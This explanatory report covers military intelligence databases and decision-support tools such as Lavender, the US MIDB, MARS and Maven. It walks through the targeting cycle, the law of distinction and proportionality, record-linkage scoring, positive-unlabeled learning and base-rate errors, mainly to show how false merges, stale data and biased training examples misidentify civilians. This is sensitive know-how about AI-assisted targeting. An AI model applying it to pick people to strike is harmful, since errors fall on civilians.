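# Intelligence databases that support military analysts, and how they differ from autonomous targeting systems

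## How an army turns intelligence into a decision to strike

Military intelligence staffs keep databases about the enemy's people, buildings and equipment. Software links the entries, so an analyst who looks up a person or a workshop can see information from intercepted calls, satellite images and informants in one place. Armies class this software as a decision-support tool, meaning that it gives people information, forecasts or suggestions but leaves the decision to them. Critics say that some of these tools in effect choose whom to bomb.

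The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Lavender, a tool the Israeli military used in the Gaza war. Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024 two Israeli publications, +972 and Local Call, described Lavender as an AI-based system for identifying people to assassinate. UPI (2024), citing The Guardian, gave a figure of 37,000 alleged Hamas targets. The IDF (the Israel Defense Forces) told The Guardian that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, which means linking records from different sources that seem to concern the same person, object or place. It added that Lavender was "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully test the press reports without access to the software. But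 the IDF's second statement would also be true of a list of unconfirmed operatives who were not yet eligible for attack. People become "confirmed" or "eligible" only through a procedure, so how much those words mean depends on how the procedure works.

### What each kind of intelligence can show

The UK Ministry of Defence's manual *Intelligence, Counter-Intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* groups intelligence collection by source.

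Signals intelligence comes from electromagnetic emissions. Some are communications, such as phone calls, radio messages and data links. The rest are signals such as radar pulses, which analysts compare with stored signatures of known equipment to learn what is transmitting and something about who operates it. An intercepted call can show that two phones were in touch and what the speakers said, but not, by itself, who was holding the phones or whether a speaker was lying, joking or talking in code.

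Imagery can show a building's position and size and the number of lorries in its yard. The UK Ministry of Defence insists that a picture becomes intelligence only after a trained analyst has worked on it. Even then, a photograph shows the outside of a building at one moment, so the analyst can only guess what people do inside.

Human sources can fill that gap, because a person who has been inside can report what goes on there and why. Trained staff gather this information by watching people, talking to them, debriefing them or interrogating prisoners. As with any testimony, sources can misremember, pass on hearsay or use their reports to settle personal grudges.

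Captured documents and phones are valuable because the adversary created their contents for its own use. A membership roll is strong evidence that someone belonged to an organisation when the roll was written. But that person may have left since, or may share a name with someone else. A payroll may include cooks as well as fighters.

Open-source intelligence covers whatever the public can lawfully see, including material behind a paywall. It is often the best evidence of civilian life, such as a clinic's opening hours or a school's web page. But anyone can post false information, and a building with no trace online may still be full of people.

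Analysts combine these sources because each can raise or lower confidence in the others. They are mostly trying to establish what a possible target is used for. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) separates a target's physical characteristics, which people or sensors can generally perceive, from its functional ones, which are "often difficult to discern" and which analysts have to infer from known facts. Analysts also have to make inferences about people, such as whether the owner of a phone they have located belongs to an armed group.

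### Whom and what an army may attack

The law on strikes mostly concerns the conclusion that a person or object is a military target. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, starts from the principle of distinction. This principle requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives.

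It is lawful to attack members of the enemy's armed forces unless they are out of the fight, for instance because they have surrendered. In a longer public account of its procedures, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) adds members of an organised armed group, "like Hamas's military wing", and anyone who directly participates in hostilities. Both categories can be hard to apply. A database entry that reads only "Hamas" does not show whether the man belongs to the military wing. NATO's targeting manual, *AJP-3.9*, notes that the Geneva Conventions do not define direct participation and that member states interpret it differently.

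A building or other object must meet two conditions before an army may strike it. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Frequently asked questions* applies this test to technology companies, whose premises are civilian unless their use makes them otherwise. Airports and power systems often serve both soldiers and civilians, and need careful analysis before a strike. NATO tells its staffs to presume that a normally civilian object is not contributing to military action if there is doubt.

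Even when a target is a lawful military objective, the principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the commander expects civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The IDF stresses that commanders judge this on what they know before a strike, not on its outcome. The principle of precaution requires attackers to do what is practicable to verify the target and spare civilians, for instance in their choice of weapon. They must also call off the attack if the target turns out not to be a military objective.

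The word "target" causes confusion throughout this process. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff use it for anything that serves the adversary and that the military is considering for action, and NATO warns that calling something a target does not mean that anyone may lawfully attack it. It is clearer to reserve "target" for a person or object that authorised people have judged lawful to attack and approved for attack. Until then, the person or object is a "candidate", or a "nomination" once somebody has proposed it.

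### One invented building, from first report to strike

Armies call this sequence the targeting cycle. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condenses the manuals of several armed forces into four phases: setting the overall aims, finding and listing targets, carrying out the attack, and assessing its effects. NATO and the United States divide the same process into six phases. As a hypothetical example, suppose an armed group fires rockets near a town that has a furniture workshop on its edge.

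An army sets its aims before anyone has heard of the workshop. A commander receives political direction to stop the rocket fire and decides that rocket production matters more than, say, the group's radio station. In NATO, the alliance's governing council approves the broad categories of targets that its forces may consider. These decisions shape every later step because they determine which reports analysts follow up.

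**Finding and listing.** When an informant says that men unload long crates at the workshop after dark, an analyst opens a database entry for it. NATO wants the entry to cover identification, location, function, significance and description. With an address and an aerial photograph, the analyst can fill in most of the identification, location and description in an afternoon. Function is harder to establish. Imagery shows vans in the yard and new vents in the roof. A phone that analysts link to the group's supply officer has been near the building twice in a week. A captured delivery note, seven months old, includes the street name. The workshop's own web page advertises kitchen tables, and a picture on it suggests that a family lives upstairs.

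All of this evidence fits a rocket workshop, but it also fits a carpenter who sells the group shelving. The analyst therefore asks for intelligence that would distinguish the two, and a drone follows one of the vans to a field from which rockets are fired the next morning. The analyst then assesses how losing the workshop would affect the group and how the group might replace it, and nominates the building as a target.

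In the IDF's account, an authorised intelligence officer must approve an analyst's identification of a target, and the intelligence officers who identify targets do not decide whether to strike them. NATO involves more people in the review. Intelligence staff at least one level above the task force coordinate an accuracy check of the proposed target's file, and the target goes on a list of candidates. A board under the task force commander, with operations, intelligence and legal staff, then considers whether the target serves the commander's objectives, whether an attack would comply with the law and how credible the sources are. If the board is satisfied, it moves the target to a list of validated targets.

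The legal adviser should have been involved from the start and may ask for more intelligence. In this case, the adviser would want to know whether the workshop is still making rockets, given the age of the delivery note, and how many people sleep upstairs. Specialists estimate the likely harm to civilians from different weapons at different hours. NATO describes that estimate as an aid to the commander's judgement, not a replacement for it. If the estimate exceeds the harm the commander has authority to accept, the decision goes to a higher level of command. The legal adviser gives advice throughout, but the commander remains responsible.

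The commander approves a strike on the workshop with a small bomb, on a night when the family is away. In NATO's system, the workshop then moves to a prioritised list, which is a formal order to engage. It was already on two earlier lists, neither of which was an order to attack. Someone who hears that a name or a building is "on a list" therefore learns very little unless they also know which list it is and who put it there.

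**Carrying out the attack.** Those who carry out the strike must still be reasonably certain of both the workshop's location and its function. On the chosen night, drone footage shows the family's car in the yard, so they postpone the strike. They carry it out two nights later, after the car has left.

**Assessing the result.** Analysts check the physical damage and whether rocket fire has decreased, then recommend either another strike or removing the workshop from the target list. NATO also wants a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties. If the rubble contains only planks and varnish, the assessment gives the army a chance to discover its mistake and correct its files.

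Blanchard and Bruun point out that in practice the phases overlap, run backwards and sometimes happen at once, and that a decision to use force can originate in any phase before the assessment. The informant, the analyst and whoever chose rocket production as a priority had each narrowed the decision before the commander saw the workshop's file.

### Planned strikes and targets that appear during fighting

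The strike on the workshop was planned, an example of "deliberate targeting". Staff knew of the building, had time to study it, and could either set an hour for the attack or hold the plan ready until it was called for. Much of war does not allow this preparation, and "dynamic targeting" covers targets that arise during the current period of operations, usually the current 24 hours. Some of these targets are already on a list, but nobody had selected them for that day's plan. Others are unexpected, and staff have to develop, validate and rank them while the opportunity lasts.

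Time-sensitive targets are those a commander has ranked as so dangerous, or so valuable and fleeting, that forces will drop other work to hit them. A mobile missile launcher is the standard example, because the army knows it exists but not where it is. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff require commanders to anticipate such targets and plan for them in advance, so that on the day forces only have to find them. Even so, NATO accepts that hitting one may mean taking more risk.

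The legal duties are the same whether a decision takes days or minutes, though which precautions are "feasible" depends on the circumstances. In practice, a faster decision leaves less time to gather new information. In the workshop example, the analyst had days to question a seven-month-old delivery note and send a drone to check, but an officer with ten minutes has to rely on what the database already holds.

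### More data than people can read

Time is also short in planned targeting, because analysts have so many possible targets to assess. Suppose the entry for the workshop took one analyst three working days. Ten thousand such entries would keep a hundred analysts busy for more than a year, and by then the early ones would need to be redone. The IDF's main argument for tools like Lavender is that analysts must work through large amounts of intelligence before they can tell whether a person or object is a valid target, because Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and hides its military assets among civilians. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Doctrine bite size JDP 2-00*, a short version of the British manual, also lists the growing volume of information as a challenge.

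Blanchard and Bruun make a similar case for software that filters and flags material, which spares analysts from reading everything by hand and gives them more time to think. They also identify speed as both a main reason armies want these tools and a main source of risk, because faster decisions allow more attacks in quick succession, before better information about each target comes in. Commanders decide whether to use the saved time for closer checking or for more strikes.

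NATO describes a searchable, integrated database as the core of its intelligence work on targets. It wants the database to contain every identified entity in the area of operations, including places on the no-strike list, which law or policy protects from attack. An analyst who looks up a workshop should therefore also find the school next door, if someone has entered it as a school.

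## How a cross-referencing database builds up layers of information

The records in such a database come from people and machines used mainly for other work. An interpreter types up a phone call, a drone crew logs a sighting of a van, and a soldier photographs a payroll. Before an analyst can see all the records about one man together, software and staff have to put them into a common form, decide which ones concern him, attach those to his entry and display the result. Each step can introduce errors that were not in the original records.

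The IDF says Lavender connects "layers of several existing intelligence sources". A layer is information of one kind, or from one source, that a database attaches to a person, object or place. A man's entry might have one layer of phone calls, another of addresses and a third of mentions in captured documents. The IDF also says that analysts have already assessed and categorised the underlying sources, and that the tool produces no intelligence an analyst could not otherwise get. That may well be true of each record, but when software links a name on a payroll to a phone, it adds the claim, found in neither record, that both belong to the same man.

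The IDF's account does not explain how Lavender makes these links, but statisticians have studied the general problem since the 1950s, and the US military has published detailed rules for its own target records. This research and these rules give a fair idea of how such a database works and where it is likely to fail.

### Putting records into a common form

The records are often stored in different places. The US Army opened a data operations centre in April 2026 partly because its datasets were on different systems or required different security clearances, according to Military Times' *Army debuts data operations center to serve as information hub* (2026).

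Once software can reach the records, it has to make them comparable. One interpreter writes "Mohammed" and another "Muhammad". A British officer reads 3/4 as 3 April, while an American reads it as 4 March. Two maps can give different coordinates for the same gate because their makers used different models of the earth's shape. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), the US military's instruction on how to write target records, therefore requires records to name the model used for a building's coordinates. The student guide of the Joint Targeting School, a training body under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, adds that staff should treat target coordinates as incomplete without an estimate of their error.

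A standard form also leaves out some information. In the US system, each facility normally has one category code for its main function. If a building has a second use, staff either mention it in a free-text statement or create a separate record. For example, if a workshop makes both furniture and rockets, and its entry has the code for weapons production, an analyst who searches by that code will find the workshop but will have to read the entry to learn about the furniture.

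### Deciding which records concern the same person

If every record carried the same identity number, linking them would be easy. Captured payrolls and intercepted calls rarely do, so software compares the details that they have in common. The standard method comes from two statisticians, Fellegi and Sunter (1969), in *A Theory for Record Linkage*. It needs two numbers for each field, such as surname or birth year:

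- *m* is the chance that the field agrees when the two records do concern the same person.
- *u* is the chance that it agrees when they concern different people.

*The Fellegi-Sunter model*, part of the documentation for the UK Ministry of Justice's free linkage program Splink, explains *m* and *u*. A low *m* mostly reflects poor or changing data, because clerks mistype dates and people move house. *u* measures how often records of different people agree by coincidence. Two strangers have about an even chance of being the same sex, so agreement on sex is very weak evidence that two records describe the same person.

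The calculation uses odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20 per cent, for example, is odds of one to four, or 0.25. When a field agrees, the software multiplies the odds of a match by *m*/*u*:

odds after the comparison = odds before × (*m*₁/*u*₁) × (*m*₂/*u*₂) × …

When a field disagrees, the multiplier is (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*) instead. This is normally below one, so it lowers the odds.

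Suppose an army captures a payroll that lists an armed group's supply officer, and it also holds a civil register of a million people. An analyst wants to know whether a particular entry in the register is the supply officer. Before any comparison, the odds are about one in a million. The surname, birth year and home district then all agree, and so does a phone number. With invented but plausible values for *m* and *u*, the odds develop like this:

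| Field that agrees | *m* | *u* | *m*/*u* | Odds so far | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 0.000095 | 0.01% |
| Birth year | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 | 0.0043 | 0.4% |
| District | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 | 0.06 | 6% |
| Phone number | 0.80 | 0.00001 | 80,000 | 4,788 | 99.98% |

Agreement on the first three fields multiplies the odds of a match by 59,850, but the match is still only about 6 per cent likely. In a register of a million people, about 10,000 strangers share the officer's surname. About 200 of them also share his birth year, and about ten of those live in his district. The officer's own entry agrees on all three fields only about 60 per cent of the time, because of errors and house moves. So there are about ten wrong entries that fit for every 0.6 right ones. An analyst who sees only one of these entries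 may find the three matching details convincing, because the other nine people aren't on the screen.

The result is also sensitive to the values chosen. If one person in 20 has the officer's surname, rather than one in 100, about fifty strangers fit and the probability falls to around 1 per cent.

A matching phone number is strong evidence because few strangers share one, but relatives may. Suppose the officer's brother lives in the same house and uses the same phone. His register entry agrees with the payroll on surname, district and phone, and differs only on birth year. That difference divides the odds by about ten, but the formula still gives him a 92 per cent probability of being a match. The officer's own entry scores 99.98 per cent, although the two men cannot both be the person on the payroll.

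Multiplying the ratios goes wrong because it assumes that the fields agree or disagree independently of each other. Resnick (2017), in *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm*, points out that they often do not. Two different people with the same first name are more likely than average to share a surname too, because names vary by ethnic group. Family members tend to share a surname, address and phone number all at once.

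A phone that changes hands causes a different problem. If the officer gave his phone to a nephew after the payroll was written, the software can correctly match the payroll and the register to the same man, but the army will still attach this week's calls to the wrong person. The basic formula does not account for the age of a record.

### Where to set the cut-offs

Fellegi and Sunter's method sorts pairs of records into three groups by how probable a match is. The software links pairs above an upper cut-off, keeps pairs below a lower one separate, and sends those in between to a person. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a review of the field, recounts their proof that once the user has decided what rates of false links and missed links to accept, no other rule leaves fewer pairs for people to review.

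The proof only helps if the values of *m* and *u* are right, and usually nobody knows them in advance. *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016) explains that the standard approach treats all the compared pairs as a mixture of true matches and non-matches, and estimates the values from the pattern of agreements. *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* (2019) calls the promise of the method "elusive" in practice, because setting the weights and cut-offs requires a very good statistical model.

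Linking records is probably harder for an army than for a statistical office. Most people in a census have no reason to hide, but members of an armed group use aliases and swap phones. This lowers *m*, the probability that two records of the same person agree on a given detail, for the people the army is looking for. If staff estimate *m* from the whole population, the software will tend to miss links between careful fighters' records and easily link the records of civilians, whose details stay the same from year to year.

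Large files are also difficult to match, because comparing every record in one file of a million with every record in another takes a trillion comparisons. Software therefore sorts the records first and compares only pairs that share something, such as a district. If it sorts by district, it never compares the new record of a man who has moved to another district with his old one. *Revisiting the probabilistic method* notes that such missed links are hard to measure because so many pairs are never compared.

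Matching records by hand can be less accurate than using computers. *Record Linkage*, a training presentation on the website of Eustat, the Basque statistics office, covers three rounds of matching. In the first, 3,000 clerks worked without computers for six months, and 5 per cent of their matches were false. By 1990, computers made three quarters of the matches, 200 clerks finished the rest in six weeks, and the false match rate was 0.2 per cent. These figures give some support to the IDF's claim that its tools reduce errors, although they come from a different kind of work. Even at a false match rate of 0.2 per cent, a database with 100,000 links would contain 200 false ones.

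### Attaching each layer with its source and date

Once the software or an analyst has assigned a record to its place, the record becomes part of an entry. The US rules show what an entry looks like. For decades the US military has kept its target records in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains.

Every entry needs a unique identifier. A fixed site, such as an air base, has a ten-character "Basic Encyclopedia" number, named after a compilation of places the US military might want to attack. A five-character suffix identifies one building or facility within the site. People also get codes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give EYISO00001 as a possible code for a Somali pirate. Its letters stand for the organisation that created the record, the type of entry and the person's allegiance.

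A designated agency, called the "responsible producer", controls the basic record of a building, and other users have to ask it for changes. However, whoever creates a record about a person owns that record.

Analysts add information to an entry in short statements called remarks. One remark describes what the place looks like, another what it does for the enemy, and another what an attack on it would achieve. Each carries a security classification and a date. The analyst also chooses a confidence level, and if they forget, the system fills in "Truth Cannot Be Judged". A separate remark lists the sources by serial number, originator and date. Drone video and other material that does not fit into the MIDB goes into an electronic folder for the target, so that reviewers can see it.

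In principle, a reader can trace any statement back to a report. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff define the date on a remark as the day someone created or revised it, which can be much later than the day anyone last looked at the building. If an analyst tidies up a sentence in 2026, it gets a 2026 date, even if the newest photograph behind it is from 2015. To find out how old the evidence is, a reader has to check the list of sources.

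The instruction's sample entry, for an invented communications station, illustrates the point, perhaps by accident. Its remarks date from April 2012, so the entry looks up to date, but a graphic from July 2008 has a patch marked "Unidentified Area". In the review comments, the US agency for satellite imagery says the label should read "Recreation Area" and asks for the patch to be added to the list of things that an attack might harm.

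In the earlier example, a good entry for the furniture workshop would record at least two dates for the captured delivery note, when it was written and when soldiers found it. It would also keep the informant's report about the crates separate from any conclusion an analyst drew from it. If the informant turned out to be lying, staff could then remove his report and see what information was left.

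### When the layers disagree

When two statements in a database contradict each other, the newer one can replace the older. This keeps the entry short but destroys evidence if the newer statement is wrong. The database can also keep both and leave the reader to judge, or a person can investigate and write a single agreed version.

In US practice, when two commands need the same target for different plans, they are supposed to agree on one set of statements. They may add a statement if they think it would make things clearer, but the existing one stays. An analyst who finds a mistake in the national record sends a change request to the responsible producer. This protects the record from careless edits, but the person who spots a mistake often cannot correct it. Analysts can also add an optional remark on intelligence gaps, described in the instruction as "What We Don't Know" about the target.

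Even a model entry can contradict itself. In the sample, one remark places the communications station 37 kilometres west-northwest of the nearest city, and another places it 32.7 kilometres to the north-northeast. The contradiction is harmless here because the station is fictional and its coordinates are in a separate field. In a real entry, someone would have to notice the conflict between two paragraphs on different pages.

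Whether anyone notices depends partly on the display. Software can show an analyst every record with its source and date, but few people could work through all of that quickly. It can instead show a symbol on a map with a one-line summary, which is quick to read but hides disagreements between the layers. Whoever designs the summary decides which facts an analyst sees without looking for them. If the software also ranks entries by how suspicious they look, it is producing scores, which the next section covers.

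### The US target database and its successor

The MIDB lists enemy bases, and according to the student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, it is also the national database for all target lists and no-strike lists, and for the text in target folders. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom use it too. It consists of several databases that constantly copy their contents between hundreds of computers around the world, on networks with different levels of secrecy.

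The MIDB is also old. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that staff still updated the database's records largely by hand. It could not hold all the information that forces needed and did not cover areas such as cyberspace. Yet hundreds of other military systems drew on it, including the main set of targeting software.

In 2018 the DIA began work on a replacement for the MIDB, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). MARS was meant to take in much of its data automatically, including publicly available information, and to follow military units as they move, whereas the MIDB could only record them in a fixed position. One risk GAO listed was that MARS had to handle signals, text and images, and no single data structure suits all three. Another was that the systems that relied on the MIDB would need to connect to MARS,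 and some would need expensive modernisation first.

Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* reported in October 2024 that MARS was behind schedule and about to move onto the Pentagon's secret-level network. Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* later gave early 2026 as the date for full operation, after which the DIA would retire the MIDB.

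The most recent account is the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's summary of a DIA conference, *The USA Is Building a Digital Intelligence Network* (2026). It describes MARS in August 2026 as the primary source of data on foreign countries' weapons and military capabilities. The DIA's director told the conference that AI had cut the time analysts need to find information from hours to minutes. The summary does not mention MARS reaching full operation or the MIDB being retired. The DIA always intended to run the two in parallel during the changeover, and it may still be doing so.

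### The Maven Smart System

The MIDB and MARS mainly store what the US military knows about foreign forces. The Maven Smart System combines many such stores with live data on one screen. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes it as software that the US government owns and Palantir developed. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for commanders and analysts. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that every US regional command uses the system and that it displays its information on a digital map.

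Maven now takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Several feeds can pass on the same original report, so the number of feeds doesn't measure how much independent evidence there is about any one building. Manson also says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Most of these would be candidates rather than approved targets.

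US officials told Terrill that the military uses Maven to process about 6 million pages of text a day. If an analyst could read 300 pages a day, it would take 20,000 analysts to keep up. So for most of those pages, people will see only what the software extracts. If the software mistakes a landlord's name for a tenant's, an analyst will find the error only by opening the original, which they have no particular reason to do.

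Until 2026 two organisations shared the work on Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the imagery agency produced the computer-vision models, which recognise objects in pictures, while the Pentagon's digital and AI office managed the text functions. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the AI office to take over oversight of the whole system. His memo also made Maven a "program of record", which gives it stable funding.

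In October 2026 the Marine Corps announced a licence that opens Maven to all its units, including reserves. About 5,500 Marines had used the system in one month that summer. The Marines have also replaced their manual process for situation reports with a Maven application, so units now enter reports into the same system that others use to understand what is happening on the battlefield.

Maven also covers later stages of the targeting cycle than a database does. Its users can identify a target, choose a course of action and carry it out, "all from one system", as the head of the Pentagon's AI office told DefenseScoop (2026). US forces worked this way in the 2026 campaign against Iran. A shared system saves people from retyping coordinates, which causes mistakes, but it also removes some of the steps where a second person used to handle the information and might have questioned it.

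### How entries go wrong

A false merge puts one person's records into another person's entry. This is dangerous partly because the extra records make the entry look stronger. If software merges the supply officer with his brother, the combined entry has more calls, addresses and contacts than either man's own, and an analyst may mistake it for a well-documented case. Staff can separate the two only if the database has kept the original records and the reason for the merge.

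A missed link leaves an entry incomplete, and the missing record may be the one that would have protected somebody. If the officer left the group last year but an interpreter filed the report of his departure under another spelling of his name, an analyst who opens his entry will still see a supply officer. Raising the cut-off for a match prevents some false merges but causes more missed links, so an army has to decide which errors it would rather have.

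Buildings can also have duplicate records, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn, and the outlines of sites can overlap on the map. Correcting one record leaves its duplicate unchanged. During fighting, units also come across places that have no number yet. If units make up their own numbers without a common plan, people can lose track of which targets forces are striking, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's student guide.

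A record that was once correct but is now out of date is hard to detect, because nothing in the database changes when the building it describes does. Layers also go out of date at different speeds, since a runway stays in place for decades while a phone can change hands in an afternoon. The IDF says it regularly updates Lavender and verifies the data, but it does not say how often, or how many errors it finds.

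The best-known case before 2026 of outdated data leading to a mistaken strike was the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The New York Times (2026) reports that the CIA used outdated maps and poor methods, and mistook the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that database maintenance was a basic part of intelligence work and had suffered because his staff were spread too thin. Preliminary US findings also attribute the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to outdated target data.

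Provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from, matters most when a source turns out to be bad. Kathy Bukolt, who runs the MARS programme, gives an example in SIGNAL Media's *DIA Developing Order of Battle Capability for Space*. Analysts noticed that the information on two facilities did not fit together, traced the problem to a faulty data source, and found that the error had spread through hundreds of records. With MARS, they corrected the records 21 hours faster than they could have in the MIDB. Bukolt rightly presents this as a success for the new system, but she could not say how the faulty information had entered the old database or how long it had been there. Analysts also found the error because two entries happened to disagree. If the source had been wrong in the same way about both facilities, comparing them would not have exposed the error.

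The information an analyst needs may be in a system that their software does not reach. General Ashley, a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told AFCEA, a military communications association, that the "integrated" database had become hundreds of separate ones, some of which did not share data. Information about civilians is especially likely to be missing. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection, told Military Times that most military AI development had gone into finding enemy targets, and hardly any into mapping the civilian surroundings or updating no-strike lists.

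The US rules allow such gaps. Not every protected place gets its own record in the MIDB, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff give residential areas as an example. When reviewers find a protected site near a target, staff have up to 30 days after the review to propose a record for it. If no agency raises a concern about civilians, the entry reads "No Collateral Damage Considerations Submitted During IC Vetting" (IC means the intelligence community). That wording is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that no civilians are nearby.

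## When stored information becomes a score, a suggestion or a label

A simple search returns only what people have entered in a database. The same software may also produce information that nobody entered, such as a score for how likely a man is to belong to an armed group. Armies call the software a decision-support tool in either case, so an outsider can learn little from the name about what analysts get from it.

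Blanchard and Bruun divide what these tools do into three functions. A tool can describe, by filtering or flagging relevant information; predict, for instance where enemy troops will move; or recommend an action, for example by nominating a building as a target. A single tool may perform all three functions or only one.

### One man's file at each step

Suppose a delivery driver lives in the town with the furniture workshop. He may belong to the armed group, or he may just be a man with a van. Software could present him to an analyst in any of these forms:

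| Output | What the analyst sees | What no source had stated |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved record | A drone log of a white van at the workshop on Tuesday evening | Nothing, if the copy is accurate |
| Collated file | The log next to a civil register entry and a month of phone records | That the van and the phone are his |
| Alert | A notice that his phone was near the workshop three times this week | That three visits deserve an analyst's time |
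| Score | 0.87 for membership of the armed group | That he resembles known members, and how closely |
| Ranked list | His name at number 212 | That he deserves attention before number 213 |
| Label | "Member of an armed group" | That he belongs to it |
| Nomination | A proposal to consider him as a target | That he may be worth attacking |

The record, the file and the alert are all descriptive, but even the alert depends on someone's choice of how close to the workshop counts as "near" and how many visits matter. A driver who delivers there would set it off every week.

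A score is a number that a model computes to indicate how likely a person or object is to belong to a category. It is best classed as a prediction, although it concerns the present rather than the future. A score of 0.87 may mean only that a person resembles the model's examples of the category more than someone with a score of 0.80 does, not that the person has an 87 per cent probability of belonging to it.

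A ranked list contains no explicit recommendation, but Blanchard and Bruun point out that a tool for prioritising targets influences which ones its users see and concentrate on. A team that only has time to read the first 200 files will never open the driver's, because it is ranked lower.

A label is a recorded statement that a person or object belongs to a category. An analyst may write it after reading the file, or software may attach it to everyone above a certain score. Either way, the label doesn't show the uncertainty that was visible in the score of 0.87. It is also stored as a separate record, so an analyst who searches for the driver next month will find it alongside his phone records and may count them as two pieces of evidence, even though the label came from a score based on those phone records.

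Even a correct label does not settle whether an army may attack the person labelled. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, a 2016 legal analysis, argues that membership in a suspect network is not enough to make someone a lawful target. Yet Blanchard and Bruun describe tools that reportedly mark a person as a potential target because his daily movements and habits correlate with those of other suspects.

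### How a model learns from known members

To compute a score for the driver, a model needs examples to learn from. These normally include both positive and negative cases, such as photographs of tanks and of lorries. An army can collect examples of armed group members from captured rolls and interrogations, but it will have few confirmed non-members, because investigators rarely set out to confirm that someone does not belong to an armed group.

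Training a model on known members of a group and many people whose status is unknown is an example of positive-unlabeled learning. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) compares this kind of problem to medical records, which list the diseases a patient has but usually not the ones the patient doesn't have. Someone with no diagnosis of diabetes may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor. Similarly, a man who is on no membership roll may be a civilian or a member the army has not discovered. In its review of Israel's digital tools, Human Rights Watch says it believes that Lavender, or a tool with the same underlying technology, uses this method to score people in Gaza.

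The simplest method is to train the model to separate the known members from everyone else, as if everyone else were a non-member. The model then estimates the probability that a person is a *known* member. Bekker and Davis explain that this is still useful if the known members are a random sample of all members. In that case, with *c* as the share of all members that the army knows about:

probability of being a known member = *c* × probability of being a member

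Since *c* is the same for everybody, the model ranks people in the right order, and dividing its output by *c* gives the probability of membership. But to estimate *c*, the army needs to know how big the group is. Suppose it knows of 2,000 members and believes there are 20,000, so that *c* is 0.1. If the model gives the driver a 3 per cent probability of being a known member, his probability of being a member is 30 per cent. If the army then learns nothing new about him but raises its estimate of the group's size to 40,000, *c* falls to 0.05 and his probability rises to 60 per cent.

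Known members are rarely a random sample. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, write that most data of this type has a selection bias, for example because the labelled cases were easier to obtain or more obvious. Suppose an army finds most of its examples by intercepting calls, and has identified 20 per cent of the members who phone often but only 2 per cent of those who avoid phones. If the two groups are equally large, ten of every eleven known members phone often.

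This bias can make the simple model rank people in the wrong order. Its output is now the probability that a person is a member, multiplied by the chance that the army would have discovered a member with his habits. A frequent caller with a 10 per cent probability of membership scores 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. A man who avoids phones and has a 50 per cent probability scores 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01. The caller gets twice the score, although the other man is five times as likely to be a member.

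The model's results also depend on how "member" is defined. If the people choosing the training examples count cooks on the group's payroll as members, the model will learn to label cooks as members too. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* summarises press reports that a looser definition of "Hamas operative" in Gaza included police and civil defence workers.

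An army that understands how it found its examples can correct for some of the bias, for instance by giving more weight to the few examples of members who avoid phones. Bekker and colleagues found that allowing for a possible bias improved their models even when they did not know how the examples had been selected. But without confirmed non-members, it is hard to measure how often a model mistakes civilians for members. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods and found that none was best on every dataset. It also found that many researchers had tuned their methods with confirmed negative examples, which real users would not have, so an army should expect worse results than the published ones.

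### How a small error rate produces a long list of errors

Even when the error rates are known, they are easy to misread. In a hypothetical population of 1,000,000 adults, 20,000 belong to an armed group. A model correctly flags 90 per cent of the members, or 18,000 people. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 980,000 adults, which produces 9,800 false positives. These make up about 35 per cent of the resulting list of 27,800 names.

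The model's "1 per cent error rate" applies to all the non-members in the population, who outnumber members 49 to 1. Someone who applied it to the list instead might expect only about 280 mistakes. If a better model wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of non-members and still found 90 per cent of members, the list would have 18,980 names, of which 980, or about 5 per cent, would be false positives.

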